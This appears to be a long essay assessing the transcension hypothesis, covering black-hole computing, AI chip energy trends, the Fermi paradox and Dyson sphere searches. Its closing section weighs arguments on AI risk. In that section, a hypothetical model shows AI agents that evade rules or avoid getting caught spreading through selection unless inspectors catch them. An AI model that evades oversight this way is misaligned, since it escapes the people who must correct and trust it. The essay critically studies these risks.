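A black hole is useful as a computer only if the information that fell in comes back out in the Hawking radiation it emits as it evaporates. Most physicists now think it does. A user would encode the problem in the matter that forms the black hole, then work out the answer from faint correlations in the radiation. Lloyd says that nobody can be sure this is possible without a theory of quantum gravity. If it is, the computer destroys itself as it gives its answer, so it seems poorly suited to housing a civilization.

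A black hole's lifetime grows with the cube of its mass. Dvali and Osmanov calculate that a computation lasting one second needs a black hole of about 1,200 tonnes. Making one would take about 10²³ joules, as much energy as the sunlight that reaches the Earth in a week.

Dvali and Osmanov also find that many small black holes work better than one large one. Ten separate black holes have ten times the memory of one. Merging them would increase the memory to a hundred times that of one, but reading it would take a thousand times as long. They therefore expect "farms" of small black holes that give off intense radiation. This is nearly the opposite of Smart's picture, in which civilizations merge and vanish from sight.

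Dvali and Osmanov's central claim is that no other object of the same radius can store as much information as a black hole. But a civilization might be short of matter or energy rather than space. By Lloyd's formula, the one-second black hole would hold about 5 × 10²⁸ bits, while the same mass of ordinary matter, 1,200 tonnes, would hold about 200 times as many at one bit per nucleus. Black holes store more than ordinary matter of the same mass only above about 260,000 tonnes, and by Dvali and Osmanov's formula, reading one that heavy would take about five months.

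The two papers also differ on speed. Lloyd assumes that all of a black hole's energy goes into logical operations. In Dvali and Osmanov's account, each bit stored in a black hole has very little energy, so a bit in the one-second black hole takes about a second to process. If they are right, that black hole would do about 10²⁸ times fewer operations per second than Lloyd's limit allows.

Smart also lists "forward time travel" among the attractions of black holes as heavy as stars, because clocks run slowly near them. A mind hovering at 1.01 times the black hole's radius would experience one year while ten passed far away. It would see the distant future sooner, but a rival that stayed far away would get ten times as much thinking done. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that advanced minds use ever less time for each computation.

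Landauer's bound is a reason to compute in cold places, since the minimum energy needed to erase a bit is about a hundred times lower in deep space than on Earth. According to Centauri Dreams, the physicist Frank Wilczek thinks advanced quantum computing works best where it is cold and dark. Other researchers favour size over density. Centauri Dreams' *Cloud Computing at Astronomical Scales* (2021) describes a proposal by Laughlin, Adams and colleagues to build enormous computers from the carbon-rich material that old stars blow into space.

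A black hole with the mass of a star is colder than deep space, so a civilization could dump waste heat into it. I think this is the best physical argument for settling near one, though the computers would stay outside it. Sandberg, who has studied planet-sized computers, treats memory density, speed, heat and communication as separate limits. A design that does well on one may do badly on another, so physics doesn't imply a single destination for every civilization.

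### Denser chips in larger data centres

AI hardware shows both sides of the trend. The table uses NVIDIA's published figures for four generations of its GPUs. Energy per operation is calculated by dividing maximum power by peak speed. A picojoule is a trillionth of a joule.

| GPU | Year | Transistors per mm² | Energy per 16-bit operation | Maximum power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 26 million | 2.4 picojoules | 300 W |
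| A100 | 2020 | 66 million | 1.3 picojoules | 400 W |
| H100 | 2022 | 98 million | 0.7 picojoules | 700 W |
| GB300 | 2025 | 130 million | 0.6 picojoules | 1,400 W |

In eight years, transistor density rose fivefold and the energy per operation fell by about three-quarters. Most of the energy saving came before 2022. Recent chips have gained more by using shorter, less precise numbers. A GB300 uses about 0.09 picojoules for a 4-bit operation.

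Physical limits still leave a lot of room for chips to become more energy-efficient. One 16-bit operation on a GB300 uses about 200 million times Landauer's minimum energy for erasing a bit. Even if each operation erases a thousand bits, the chip uses about 200,000 times the minimum.

Computing's total power use has grown even as its components have shrunk. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, found that between 2019 and 2025 the leading AI supercomputers became about 2.5 times as fast each year but only 1.34 times as energy-efficient, so their power use roughly doubled every year. The largest in early 2025, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, needed about 300 megawatts. Later that year, Epoch listed five American sites that it expected to reach about 1,000 megawatts during 2026. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres of all kinds used 415 terawatt-hours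 of electricity in 2024, about 1.5 percent of the world's total, and expected this to reach about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030.

AI also takes up more land and material. Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana covers about 9 square kilometres, and Meta plans to expand it to 5 gigawatts. The mining company BHP estimated in 2025 that data centres used about half a million tonnes of copper a year. The silicon that does the computing accounts for very little of this land and material. A gigawatt can run about 600,000 GB300s, and their silicon would cover 1,000 square metres and weigh less than two tonnes.

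Some companies want to put data centres in orbit, where sunlight is nearly constant. Google announced Project Suncatcher in November 2025 and planned to launch two test satellites by early 2027. In January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites and described them as a first step towards a Kardashev Type II civilization.

These satellites would need to be large as well as numerous. By my estimate, a gigawatt of computing in orbit needs about 3 square kilometres of solar panels, and more than 1 square kilometre of radiators because there is no air or water to carry the heat away. The plans may fail because launching so much equipment is expensive. But they show that companies consider expanding outward when they want more computing than the local grid can power.

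### Which trend the hypothesis needs

Efficiency and total energy use can rise together because they measure different things:

power = energy per operation × operations per second

From the V100 to the GB300, energy per operation fell to about a quarter, but speed rose twentyfold, so each chip uses nearly five times as much power. The economist William Stanley Jevons described the same pattern in 1865, when more efficient steam engines were increasing Britain's use of coal, because efficiency lowers the cost of each use and people then find more uses.

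Eric Masanet and colleagues estimated in 2020 that the computing done in data centres grew more than sixfold between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use grew by only about 6 percent. Efficiency kept up with demand in those years, but it hasn't kept up with the demand for AI. Greater efficiency is one reason for the current growth, but companies are also building larger systems to get more capable models.

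Smart defines STEM compression by the resources used per unit of computation, and AI clearly fits that definition. But his conclusion that civilizations turn inward and disappear also requires their total use of energy, space and matter to stop growing, and so far AI has made that total grow faster. A civilization that kept adding more chips, however efficient, would move up Kardashev's scale.

Smart could reply that this is a growth phase, as in a young animal, and that the turn inward comes later. That is possible, but then the present trend in chips isn't evidence for that turn. In a 2026 preprint that builds on Smart's work, Pierre Van Niekerk suggests testing for the inward turn by tracking the density of computing and the energy efficiency of AI. Both would probably increase even if the hypothesis were false, since efficient chips save money. A better test would be whether the total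 energy and land used for computing fall while the amount of computing keeps growing.

Landauer's bound makes it harder for a civilization to turn inward permanently. If efficiency kept improving by a factor of 1.34 a year, ordinary chips would reach the bound in about forty years. After that, more computing would need more power, colder surroundings or reversible computers, which nobody has built at a useful scale. A civilization could also decide that it had enough computing. But as Leitl objected in the 2002 mailing-list discussion, we would not expect markets, game theory and Darwinian evolution to produce aliens that neither expand nor use much power. Even if only a few members of a civilization wanted more computing, they could still spread.

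### Thrift and energy rate density

Smart values thrift, while Chaisson's energy rate density (Φm) rewards a high flow of energy. The two are compatible under one condition, which is easiest to see by splitting Φm for a computer into two parts:

Φm = energy per operation × operations per second per kilogram

STEM compression lowers the energy used per computation and raises the amount of computing per kilogram, so Φm rises only if computing per kilogram grows by a larger factor than energy per computation falls. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin racks meet this condition because they use about a tenth of the energy per computation but do about 14 times as much computing per kilogram as the previous generation. If computing per kilogram had risen only eightfold, Φm would have fallen, although Smart would still count the racks as progress.

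Their agreement so far therefore reflects how engineers have designed chips, and it could end. For example, a reversible computer in deep space might be extremely efficient but have a very low Φm.

The two measures can differ widely for black holes. A one-kilogram black hole would have a Φm of about 10⁴⁰ erg/s/g, far above anything on Chaisson's list, for the 10⁻¹⁹ seconds it lasted. A black hole with the mass of the Sun emits so little Hawking radiation that its Φm is below 10⁻⁵⁰. If it takes in gas as fast as the pressure of the resulting light allows, the value rises to about 60,000, between a human body and a human brain. Chaisson's measure would therefore put Smart's final destination at the top, bottom or middle of the scale, depending on the black hole's mass and how much gas is falling into it.

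## What the silence of the sky says about transcension

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues at Los Alamos where all the aliens were. The Milky Way has a few hundred billion stars and is more than 10 billion years old. By most estimates, one civilization could settle it in about 10 million years, as Sandberg, Drexler and Ord note in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018). A civilization with a head start of even 1 percent of the galaxy's age could have reached every star by now, including the Sun. The Fermi paradox is the conflict between arguments like this one, which imply that alien civilizations should be common, and the absence of any sign of them.

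Smart explains the silence by proposing that civilizations are common but visible only briefly, before they turn inward to ever denser computing. Milan Ćirković's review *Fermi's Paradox* (2009) treats this as a variation on a much older idea, that advanced civilizations have become something we wouldn't recognise. It credits the idea to the Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who also posed the paradox before Fermi did. According to Universe Today's *Beyond Fermi's Paradox XI*, the transcension hypothesis assumes that life has emerged at a steady average rate. Many civilizations should then be far older than ours, so Smart can't explain the silence by saying that all civilizations are still young.

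### What Smart expects astronomers to find

Smart makes four predictions that astronomers could in principle check.

| Prediction | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Young civilizations broadcast only briefly | Radio leaks that stop within a few centuries | A civilization that leaks radio for many thousands of years |
| Galactic engineering is rare, and young civilizations do it | A few small projects in a few galaxies | A galaxy rebuilt from end to end |
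| Mature civilizations leave little lasting visible activity | Traces of old industry with nothing still running | An old civilization at work in ordinary space |
| Living planets are scarcer in the inner part of the galaxy's habitable zone, where civilizations have had longest to leave | A shortage that natural hazards can't explain | As many living planets there as further out |

The first prediction is hard to test because radio leaks are faint. Sandberg and colleagues cite an estimate that someone with our technology could detect humanity's ordinary radio emissions from about 18 parsecs (59 light-years) away. Only about 2,500 stars are that close. Few civilizations would also be leaking radio at the same time. If each leaked for 200 years, the galaxy would need to have produced 50 million civilizations over 10 billion years for an average of one to be leaking at any given time. Even if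 astronomers found a leak and watched it stop, the civilization might have died out or switched to cables rather than transcended.

The prediction about living planets is the most useful, because silence alone can't confirm it. Astronomers are starting to study the atmospheres of planets around other stars, but they are a long way from counting the ones with life. Even a shortage of living planets in the inner galaxy might not be evidence of transcension, because stars are more crowded there and a planet is more likely to be near an exploding star that could sterilise it.

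### Why silence is weak evidence

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis after an observation. For transcension (T) and silence (S), it is

P(T | S) = P(S | T) × P(T) / P(S)

P(T) is the probability of transcension before looking at the sky, P(S | T) is the probability of silence if transcension is true, and P(S) is the probability of silence overall. Silence supports transcension only to the extent that it is more likely under transcension than under the alternatives.

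Suppose you start with a 30 percent probability that life is too rare for us to have neighbours, 20 percent that civilizations die out early, 10 percent that they transcend and 40 percent that some expand visibly. The first three all lead to silence. If the fourth leaves a 10 percent chance of silence, because the expanders might not have reached us yet, the total probability of silence is 64 percent. Observing silence then raises the probability of transcension from 10 to 16 percent, but it also raises that of rare life from 30 to 47 percent and that of early extinction from 20 to 31 percent.

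Rare life is still three times as likely as transcension, as it was at the start. A longer and better search that found nothing could rule out visible expansion, but in this example it could never raise the probability of transcension above 17 percent. To raise it further, Smart needs evidence that favours transcension over the other explanations of silence. He offers his arguments from embryos and computer chips as such evidence, but they don't show that civilizations disappear.

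### How likely are we to be alone?

Estimates of the number of civilizations usually start from an equation that the astronomer Frank Drake proposed in 1961:

N = R* × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

N is the number of detectable civilizations in the Milky Way. R* is the number of stars that form each year, fp is the fraction of those stars with planets, and ne is the number of habitable planets per star with planets. The next three factors are the fraction of habitable planets that develop life, the fraction of planets with life that develop intelligence, and the fraction of intelligent species that become detectable. L is how many years a civilization stays detectable.

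People usually enter a single best guess for each factor in the Drake equation, which hides how little they know. Suppose you think it equally likely that life starts on one habitable planet in a thousand or on one in 10³⁰. The average is about one in two thousand, which would mean many planets in the galaxy have life. But there is still a 50 percent chance that Earth has the only life in the galaxy.

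Sandberg and colleagues use an invented example to show how large this effect can be. Nine factors each lie between 0 and 0.2, and their product is the chance that a star has a civilization. Using the midpoint of 0.1 for every factor gives an average of 100 civilizations among 100 billion stars, and the chance of an empty galaxy is less than 1 in 10⁴³. Drawing each factor at random from its range leaves the galaxy empty 21 percent of the time.

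They then put realistic ranges into the Drake equation. The origin of life is by far the most uncertain factor, since nobody knows how it happened or how much luck it took. They therefore let its rate vary over hundreds of powers of ten. The average number of civilizations is 27 million, but the median is 0.32, because a few very optimistic combinations pull up the average. They find a 52 percent chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38 percent chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

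These percentages measure ignorance, and they depend on how the three researchers described it. When they drew the factors from other people's published guesses, the chance of being alone in the galaxy fell to 30 percent. When they set every factor except the origin of life to the most optimistic value in the literature, the chance was 41 percent. All of these figures are high enough that an empty sky shouldn't be surprising.

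The silence of the sky makes it more likely that we are alone, but how much more depends on what civilizations do. Finding no radio signals from 1,000 stars raises the probability only from 52 to 53 percent. The absence of alien settlers raises it to 99.6 percent if at least some civilizations would settle the galaxy. Someone certain of transcension would reject that last figure, because on Smart's account nobody settles the galaxy. The missing settlers would then be no evidence either way, and the probability would stay near 52 percent. Even a firm believer in transcension should therefore think it quite likely that nobody else is in the galaxy.

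### The trouble with "invariably"

In the full title of *The transcension hypothesis*, Smart claims that sufficiently advanced civilizations "invariably leave our universe". He needs a word that strong. If N civilizations each have a probability p of expanding, and each decides independently, the chance that none of them expands is

(1 − p)ᴺ

If 1,000 civilizations each have a 1 percent chance of expanding, the chance that none does is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004 percent. For at least even odds of silence, each civilization's chance of expanding has to be below about 0.07 percent, or 1 in 1,400. With a million civilizations, it has to be below 1 in 1.4 million.

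Smart could avoid this by supposing there are very few civilizations. If there have been only three within reach of us, and each had a 1 percent chance of expanding, the chance that none expanded is 97 percent. But even if each had a 50 percent chance, the chance that none expanded would still be one in eight. The fewer civilizations there are, the less we need transcension to explain why we haven't seen them.

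A better defence is that civilizations don't decide independently. If the laws of physics make expansion pointless, they make it pointless for everyone, so all 1,000 civilizations might stay home for the same reason. Someone who is 99 percent sure of such a law should be at least 99 percent sure of silence. Smart has this kind of law in mind, but it isn't part of known physics. Some computing tasks work better in large, spread-out machines, and a civilization could send out probes and also build dense computers at home.

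A civilization also contains many groups, and any one of them could launch a self-copying probe during the long period before the civilization transcends. The probe could keep copying itself even if everyone else later turned inward. Smart suggests that advanced civilizations would come to see one-way messages and probes as unethical, because these would make the civilizations that received them more alike. That is possible, but every group capable of launching a probe would have to agree.

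### Are failures of development rare enough?

Smart would count expansion as a late failure of development, and he calls such failures "statistically very rare". The table lists some rates from human biology to compare with the required 1 in 1,400. The first three are rounded figures from public health statistics. The fourth is an estimate for Finland that Eeva-Maria Laitinen and colleagues published in 2011.

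| Failure | Approximate rate | Chance that 1,000 people in a row avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Major birth defect | 1 in 33 births | Less than 1 in a trillion |
| Heart defect at birth | 1 in 100 births | 0.004% |
| Stillbirth after 20 weeks of pregnancy | 1 in 175 births | 0.3% |
| Kallmann syndrome, in which puberty doesn't start or doesn't finish | 1 in 48,000 people | 98% |

Most of these failures are far too common to support Smart's argument. Kallmann syndrome occurs late in development, as he specifies, and is rare enough that at the same failure rate, probably none of 1,000 civilizations would fail. But with a million civilizations, the chance that none fails is about 1 in a billion. Smart also treats intelligence as a normal result of a universe's development, so he should expect many civilizations.

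Comparing expansion with a birth defect also understates the problem for the hypothesis, because a defect stays in one body, while a civilization that expands can spread until it is the easiest one to see. Cancer is a closer match, since it starts when a cell escapes the body's controls and multiplies. Only a tiny fraction of the roughly 30 trillion cells in a human body ever start a cancer, yet about 40 percent of people develop one, a figure that *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) uses for a different purpose. Development can therefore fail visibly in the whole even when it is extremely reliable in each part.

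In his 2021 essay for Centauri Dreams, Smart described the hypothesis more cautiously than before, as the idea that advanced intelligence everywhere "may be developmentally-fated" to go inward. This version is easier to believe, but if it allows even a small share of civilizations to expand, it no longer explains the silence.

### Searches for waste heat

A civilization that uses a lot of energy can't hide it completely. The energy it collects from a star has to leave as heat, or its machines would keep getting hotter. Machines near room temperature would give off most of that heat as infrared light with a wavelength near 10 micrometres. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested looking for stars surrounded by enough collectors to turn much of their light into infrared. People now call this a Dyson sphere, although it would probably be a swarm of separate objects.

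The largest search of other galaxies used WISE, a NASA telescope that mapped the whole sky in infrared. In 2015 Roger Griffith, Jason Wright and colleagues examined about 100,000 galaxies and found none in which a civilization could be turning more than 85 percent of the starlight into waste heat. This suggests that fewer than about 3 galaxies in 100,000 contain such a civilization. Only a small number of the galaxies could have been above 50 percent, and dust can produce the same effect. The survey is good evidence that galaxy-wide civilizations using that much energy are not common, but it could easily miss one that used 1 percent of its galaxy's light.

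*Project Hephaistos* (Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2024) combined WISE data with two other surveys, covering about 5 million stars in the Milky Way. It found seven stars with unexplained extra infrared light, all of them red dwarfs, which are small and dim. Something seemed to be turning roughly 7 to 17 percent of their light into heat. A disc of warm dust could do that, but astronomers had seen such bright discs only around red dwarfs with signs of youth, and these seven had none.

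Another possibility was that each star happened to lie in front of a distant, dusty galaxy. WISE's images are blurry at these wavelengths, so the two would appear as one object. Tongtian Ren, Michael Garrett and Andrew Siemion looked for radio sources near the seven stars in *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* (2024) and found them near three. Red dwarfs rarely emit steady radio waves that strong, but galaxies often do. Ren and colleagues then checked older images of six of the seven stars, plus three other candidates, in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026).

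In the table, an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree.

| Candidate | Result of the follow-up |
|---|---|
| A | Radio source 4.9 arcseconds away, probably a galaxy |
| B | Radio source 0.4 arcseconds away, with strong evidence of a background galaxy |
| C | Another object 3.5 arcseconds away in near-infrared images |
| D | The Webb telescope shows a galaxy about 1 arcsecond away |
| E | The Webb telescope shows a galaxy about 1 arcsecond away |
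| F | No obvious sign of a background galaxy in older images |
| G | Radio source 5.0 arcseconds away |

The best evidence comes from the James Webb Space Telescope, which observed candidates D and E in 2025. In a later *Project Hephaistos* paper, Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) calculate that a Dyson sphere would be so close to its star that even Webb would see the two as a single point. The images show a separate object beside each star. Spectra show that both objects are galaxies. Light from one has travelled for more than 7 billion years, and light from the other for about 4 billion. At a wavelength of 15 micrometres, the star supplies only about 2 percent of the light in D and 10 percent in E, and neither star shows a clear excess of infrared light of its own.

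The original team thought background galaxies could explain only a few candidates. They estimated that about 12 stars in a million would have a suitable galaxy close enough to confuse WISE. They applied this rate to the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at the longer wavelengths, which gives about two cases. But WISE may have detected some of those stars at these wavelengths only because a galaxy behind them made them look brighter. Applying the rate to all 5 million stars gives about 60 cases. Zackrisson and colleagues think 60 is too high, since other checks would have removed many of those cases, but they conclude that background galaxies could explain all seven candidates.

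Candidate F remains unexplained, but that means little, because D had looked just as clean in the older images. These results fit transcension, but they also fit every other explanation of the silence. A confirmed Dyson sphere would not have refuted transcension, since Smart allows young civilizations some large-scale engineering. Astronomers would have to show that the sphere was very old, or find many spheres, to have evidence against his hypothesis.

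### Vidal's star-eaters

Clément Vidal thinks astronomers may have already seen aliens. In many binary stars, a white dwarf, neutron star or black hole pulls gas from its companion. In 2016 Vidal proposed that some of these dense objects are civilizations, which he called "stellivores" because they would feed on stars. He argued that a very dense body fed by a star would rank high on both Kardashev's scale and Barrow's. He also compared the flow of gas to an animal's metabolism.

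Ordinary physics explains the flow well. The companion swells, or the two stars spiral closer together, until the denser star's gravity can pull gas from the companion's outer layers. Vidal accepts that his idea is unproven and says it could be tested with existing data. A convincing test would have to show that something regulates the flow in a way that the stars' masses, orbits and magnetic fields can't explain.

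Vidal agrees with Smart that advanced civilizations become denser, but not that they fall silent. Neutron stars and black holes that take in gas are among the brightest X-ray sources in the sky. If some of them are civilizations, advanced minds remain visible, and part of the Fermi paradox comes from our failure to recognise them.

### Waiting for a colder universe

*That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) suggests that advanced civilizations are asleep, waiting for the universe to cool. The paper calls this aestivation, the word for an animal's sleep through a hot summer. Under Landauer's bound, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit falls with temperature. The radiation that fills space is now at about 3 kelvin, and as the universe expands it will cool, approaching a final temperature of about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin in 1.4 trillion years. A joule saved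 until then could erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it could today.

Unlike Smart's civilizations, aestivators would expand first, to claim as much matter as possible, and then leave machines to guard it while they slept. The machines might also stop younger civilizations from colonising the galaxy. The aestivation hypothesis therefore handles exceptions better than Smart's does. Sandberg and colleagues admit that one unusual civilization could break any explanation that requires every civilization to make the same choice, but a single old civilization that polices a large region could keep it quiet by force.

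The hypothesis also predicts visible effects. Sleepers who wanted to save matter might prevent the heaviest stars from forming, since these collapse into black holes and trap matter. Those who also valued dark matter, which makes up most of a galaxy's mass, might steer galaxies away from collisions. Moving a galaxy over a billion years would produce as much light as 500 trillion Suns, and astronomers have seen nothing like it.

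Charles Bennett, a pioneer of reversible computing, disputes the reason for waiting. *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (Bennett, Hanson and Riedel, 2019) points out that a computer can put its waste entropy into any system that isn't yet as disordered as it could be, not just the background radiation. For example, an engine running between a hot object and a cold one can erase errors and push their entropy into the cold object. The number of bits it can erase depends on how far the two objects are from equilibrium, not on the temperature of the sky.

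Waiting would help a civilization only after it had taken control of all the matter it could reach and used up every such difference. Until then, the cooling of the universe is another reason to expand, because even a box of today's background radiation becomes useful once everything outside is colder. This is also a problem for Smart's hypothesis. If minds want to compute as much as possible, stars that shine into empty space are a waste, and those minds have a reason to do something about them that we could see.

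The size of that waste depends on the civilization's technology. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a typical star radiates away less than a tenth of 1 percent of its mass over its lifetime. A civilization that could turn matter completely into energy might not bother to save the rest of the starlight, while one that relied on fusion would lose most of its fuel by waiting.

### Civilizations that expand and are on their way

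The economist Robin Hanson takes the opposite view from Smart. In the model he built with Martin and others, some civilizations are "grabby", meaning that they expand fast, visibly change everything they control and stop only when they meet one another. Quiet civilizations, which would include the ones Smart describes, don't do all of these things.

The model assumes that evolution has to get through n very unlikely steps to produce a civilization, so the chance of finishing by time t grows as tⁿ. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 64 times the chance. Some small stars will shine for trillions of years, so unless their planets are unsuitable for life, nearly all civilizations should appear long after today. Hanson and colleagues explain our early arrival by proposing that grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe, and that a species like ours can only appear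 before they do.

Fast expansion would also explain why we can't see expanding civilizations. Ignoring the expansion of space, light from a civilization a billion light-years away takes a billion years to reach us. If the civilization spreads at half the speed of light, it arrives a billion years after its light does, which leaves plenty of time to notice it. At 90 percent, it arrives only about 110 million years after its light. A civilization spreading that fast would soon occupy most of the places from which observers could see it, so observers whom no civilization has reached will usually see an empty sky.

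By this estimate, grabby civilizations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe's volume, and we could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. These numbers depend heavily on the assumption that humanity arose at a typical time for such civilizations to begin. But the model shows that silence is compatible with rapid expansion as well as with a turn inward. Smart expects the silence to last, while Hanson expects it to end.

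The model also implies that quiet civilizations must rarely turn grabby if we have quiet neighbours. If quiet civilizations last a million years on average, fewer than about 1 in 10,000 can turn grabby for us to expect even one other ever to have existed in our galaxy. For us to expect one to be active there now, the fraction must be below about 1 in 10 million. A galaxy full of transcended civilizations would require a far lower fraction still, or zero.

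Smart and Hanson both assume we would notice expansion. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) questions this, arguing that the failure to find galaxy-wide civilizations doesn't rule out machines that spread while using little energy. Vinn (2026), in *Is Technological Civilization the Universal Culmination of Intellectual Evolution?*, goes further and suggests that sufficiently advanced minds may not need technology at all, an idea that no search for machines could provide evidence against.

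Quiet machines are easier to test for. The paper on quiet expansion cites a proposal by Paul Davies and Robert Wagner to search spacecraft images of the Moon for alien artefacts, which could survive there for a very long time. Smart could attribute a single dead probe to a young civilization that later turned inward, but a network of old, working probes would be very hard to reconcile with transcension.

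## What the schemes imply about the risks of AI

Chaisson concludes that nobody should try to halt the growth of machines, and Smart concludes that advanced AI will be kinder than we are. Other writers hope that AI will succeed humanity, while Christian hopes that humanity will learn to manage its own power. None of these conclusions follows from a history of rising complexity without further premises, and most of the disagreement is about those premises.

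### Chaisson's advice not to halt the machines

Chaisson asks whether people should try to preserve their humanity by halting the growth of machines, and answers that "we should not and could not". His argument runs roughly like this:

1. Energy rate density has risen throughout the history of the universe, through natural processes.
2. The growth of machines continues that rise.
3. People therefore can't stop it.
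4. They also shouldn't try.

In Chaisson's account, human choices drive the growth of machines, because manufacturers try out new features and customers decide which ones last. People can therefore change the trend by choosing differently. For example, the world's stock of nuclear warheads rose for about forty years, to roughly 70,000 in 1986, and governments have since cut it by more than 80 percent. AI would be harder to limit because it has far more commercial uses and warheads are easier to count, but these obstacles have to do with markets and treaties rather than energy rate density.

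The claim that people could not stop machines also fits badly with the rest of Chaisson's paper. He writes that evolution is not a predictive science, and that his data can't show whether humans will merge with machines, coexist with them or lose to them. If so, the data can hardly show that no government could slow AI down. He also asks whether humanity might go extinct through "loss of control to machines", and says that evolution has "few winners and mostly losers". Anyone who takes that possibility seriously has a reason to slow AI down if they can.

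His one reason that concerns people's interests is that growing complexity has improved health, education and welfare. This is a good argument for technology in general, but not for a machine that would leave people worse off.

Chaisson also takes comfort from earlier milestones that led to coexistence, such as plants and animals adapting to each other. The effect of humans on other mammals is a less comforting example. Boudry and Friederich note in *The Selfish Machine?* that humans and their livestock now make up more than 96 percent of the total mass of mammals. Wild mammals still coexist with humans, but under conditions that humans set.

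### Does complexity make minds kinder?

Smart expects safety to come from complexity itself. His argument in *The Goodness of the Universe* has three steps:

1. Networks that last become more stable and more ethical as they grow more complex.
2. Advanced AI will be a network of this kind.
3. Advanced AI will therefore be more ethical and more self-restrained than people.

Smart admits that there is "little science today to prove or disprove such beliefs". His main evidence is the decline of violence over human history, as Steven Pinker and Rutger Bregman describe it. Critics dispute the decline, but even if it is real, violence can fall on average while the worst case gets worse. A person today is probably less likely to die by violence than a medieval peasant was, yet one nuclear war could kill more people than all medieval wars combined. The most serious risks from AI are also of rare,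 very large disasters.

Smart also argues that mature networks should be more stable because development fails less often in an adult than in a newly fertilised egg. A commenter called Alex replied that the difference may be survivorship bias, because embryos with serious defects die early. Smart answered that maturity also makes each organism more stable, and said his intuition was that this effect matters more.

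The commenter's effect can be large. Suppose that half of 1,000 embryos are fragile, with a 50 percent chance of failing at each stage, and half are sturdy, with a 2 percent chance. The overall failure rate falls from 26 percent at the first stage to 18 percent at the second and 12 percent at the third, although no embryo has become safer. Another problem with Smart's comparison is that he lists ageing and death among the normal stages of development, so if AI is humanity's offspring, it could develop well while we die out.

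Smart (2026) applied these ideas to current AI in an essay for *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age*, a report of expert views from the Imagining the Digital Future Center. He writes that people are domesticating their machines by retiring the ones that don't live well with humans. He also thinks AI is developing immune systems, in which AIs check one another for deception and security flaws.

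But an immune system protects the body it belongs to, and AIs that audit other AIs will protect people only if someone has trained them to. A population can also suffer very heavy losses before it acquires immunity. When Australia released the myxoma virus in 1950 to control its rabbits, the virus at first killed more than 99 percent of the rabbits it infected. The rabbits evolved resistance only because the few survivors bred.

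Smart also hopes for a balance between the centralised AIs that companies and governments run and the personal AIs that serve their owners. If a central system overreached, millions of personal AIs would resist it. This could be a useful check, but he expects the major AI providers to host many of the personal AIs, so the same few companies might control both sides. He expects people to grant AIs rights eventually. If those include a right not to be deleted, people will find it harder to retire badly behaved AIs, which would weaken the domestication he relies on.

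Natural Alignment's *A biomicry approach to designing safer, more ethical, and loyal AI systems*, from a newsletter about Smart's ideas, predicts that the nature of our universe will force designers to copy more and more of biology's evolutionary and developmental methods. Even if they do, the results may not be safe, since the same methods also produced parasites such as tapeworms. Wolves and dogs have nearly the same genes and develop in nearly the same way, yet dogs make much better pets, largely because people chose which ones could breed.

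Recent research on AI gives Smart's hope some support, but not his explanation. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues found that training older versions of the AI model Claude to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut the models' own misbehaviour to about zero on one test of fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about the principles Claude should follow, and on stories of AIs behaving well, also helped. When the researchers instead trained the models directly on cases like those in the test, they did better on that test but not in separate audits. So good behaviour can carry over to new situations, depending on how people teach it. None of this training made the network larger, so greater complexity can't explain the improvement.

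Alignment training often changes a model's behaviour only in narrow contexts. If ethics came reliably with complexity, developers should find it easier to instil ethics in today's very complex models.

A more practical argument for safety is economic. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, the researcher Davidad argues that misaligned products don't sell, so the market now favours alignment. He puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 5 percent, which would still be an extraordinary risk for a commercial product. Customers can reject an AI that they catch lying, but they are less likely to reject one that flatters them or one whose faults show up only in rare situations.

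### Would selection favour selfish AI?

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks also compares AI with evolving life, but reaches the opposite conclusion from Smart. In 2023 he argued that:

1. Natural selection acts wherever things vary, pass on their traits and differ in how well they spread.
2. AI systems meet these conditions.
3. Natural selection usually favours selfish behaviour.
4. The most successful AIs will therefore tend to be selfish, at people's expense.

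A system is "selfish" in this sense if it behaves in ways that help it spread, whether or not it has any intentions. In one of Hendrycks's examples, some companies tell their AI agents never to break the law, while others tell them only not to get caught breaking it. The agents with the weaker rule have more options, so they tend to do better and their design spreads.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI meets the three minimal conditions, but say these don't determine which traits spread. Dogs meet them too, and people have bred many dogs for obedience. As long as people decide which AIs to copy, AI is domesticated and selfishness will usually be a disadvantage. But Boudry and Friederich agree that the danger could be grave if AIs "go feral" and copy themselves without supervision. They add that domesticated AI can also be dangerous, since people breed fighting dogs and an army might want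 lethal AI.

Hendrycks can be right about the pressure from competition, and Boudry and Friederich can also be right about the power of breeders. The outcome depends on how often people can spot the trait they want to remove. Suppose that half of all AI agents are obedient and half are evasive. In each round, users make two copies of every obedient agent and three of every evasive one, because bending the rules gets more done, and then retire the old agents. After ten rounds, 98 percent of agents are evasive. If inspectors catch and delete half of the evasive copies each round, the share falls to 5 percent instead. If they catch one in three, it stays at half.

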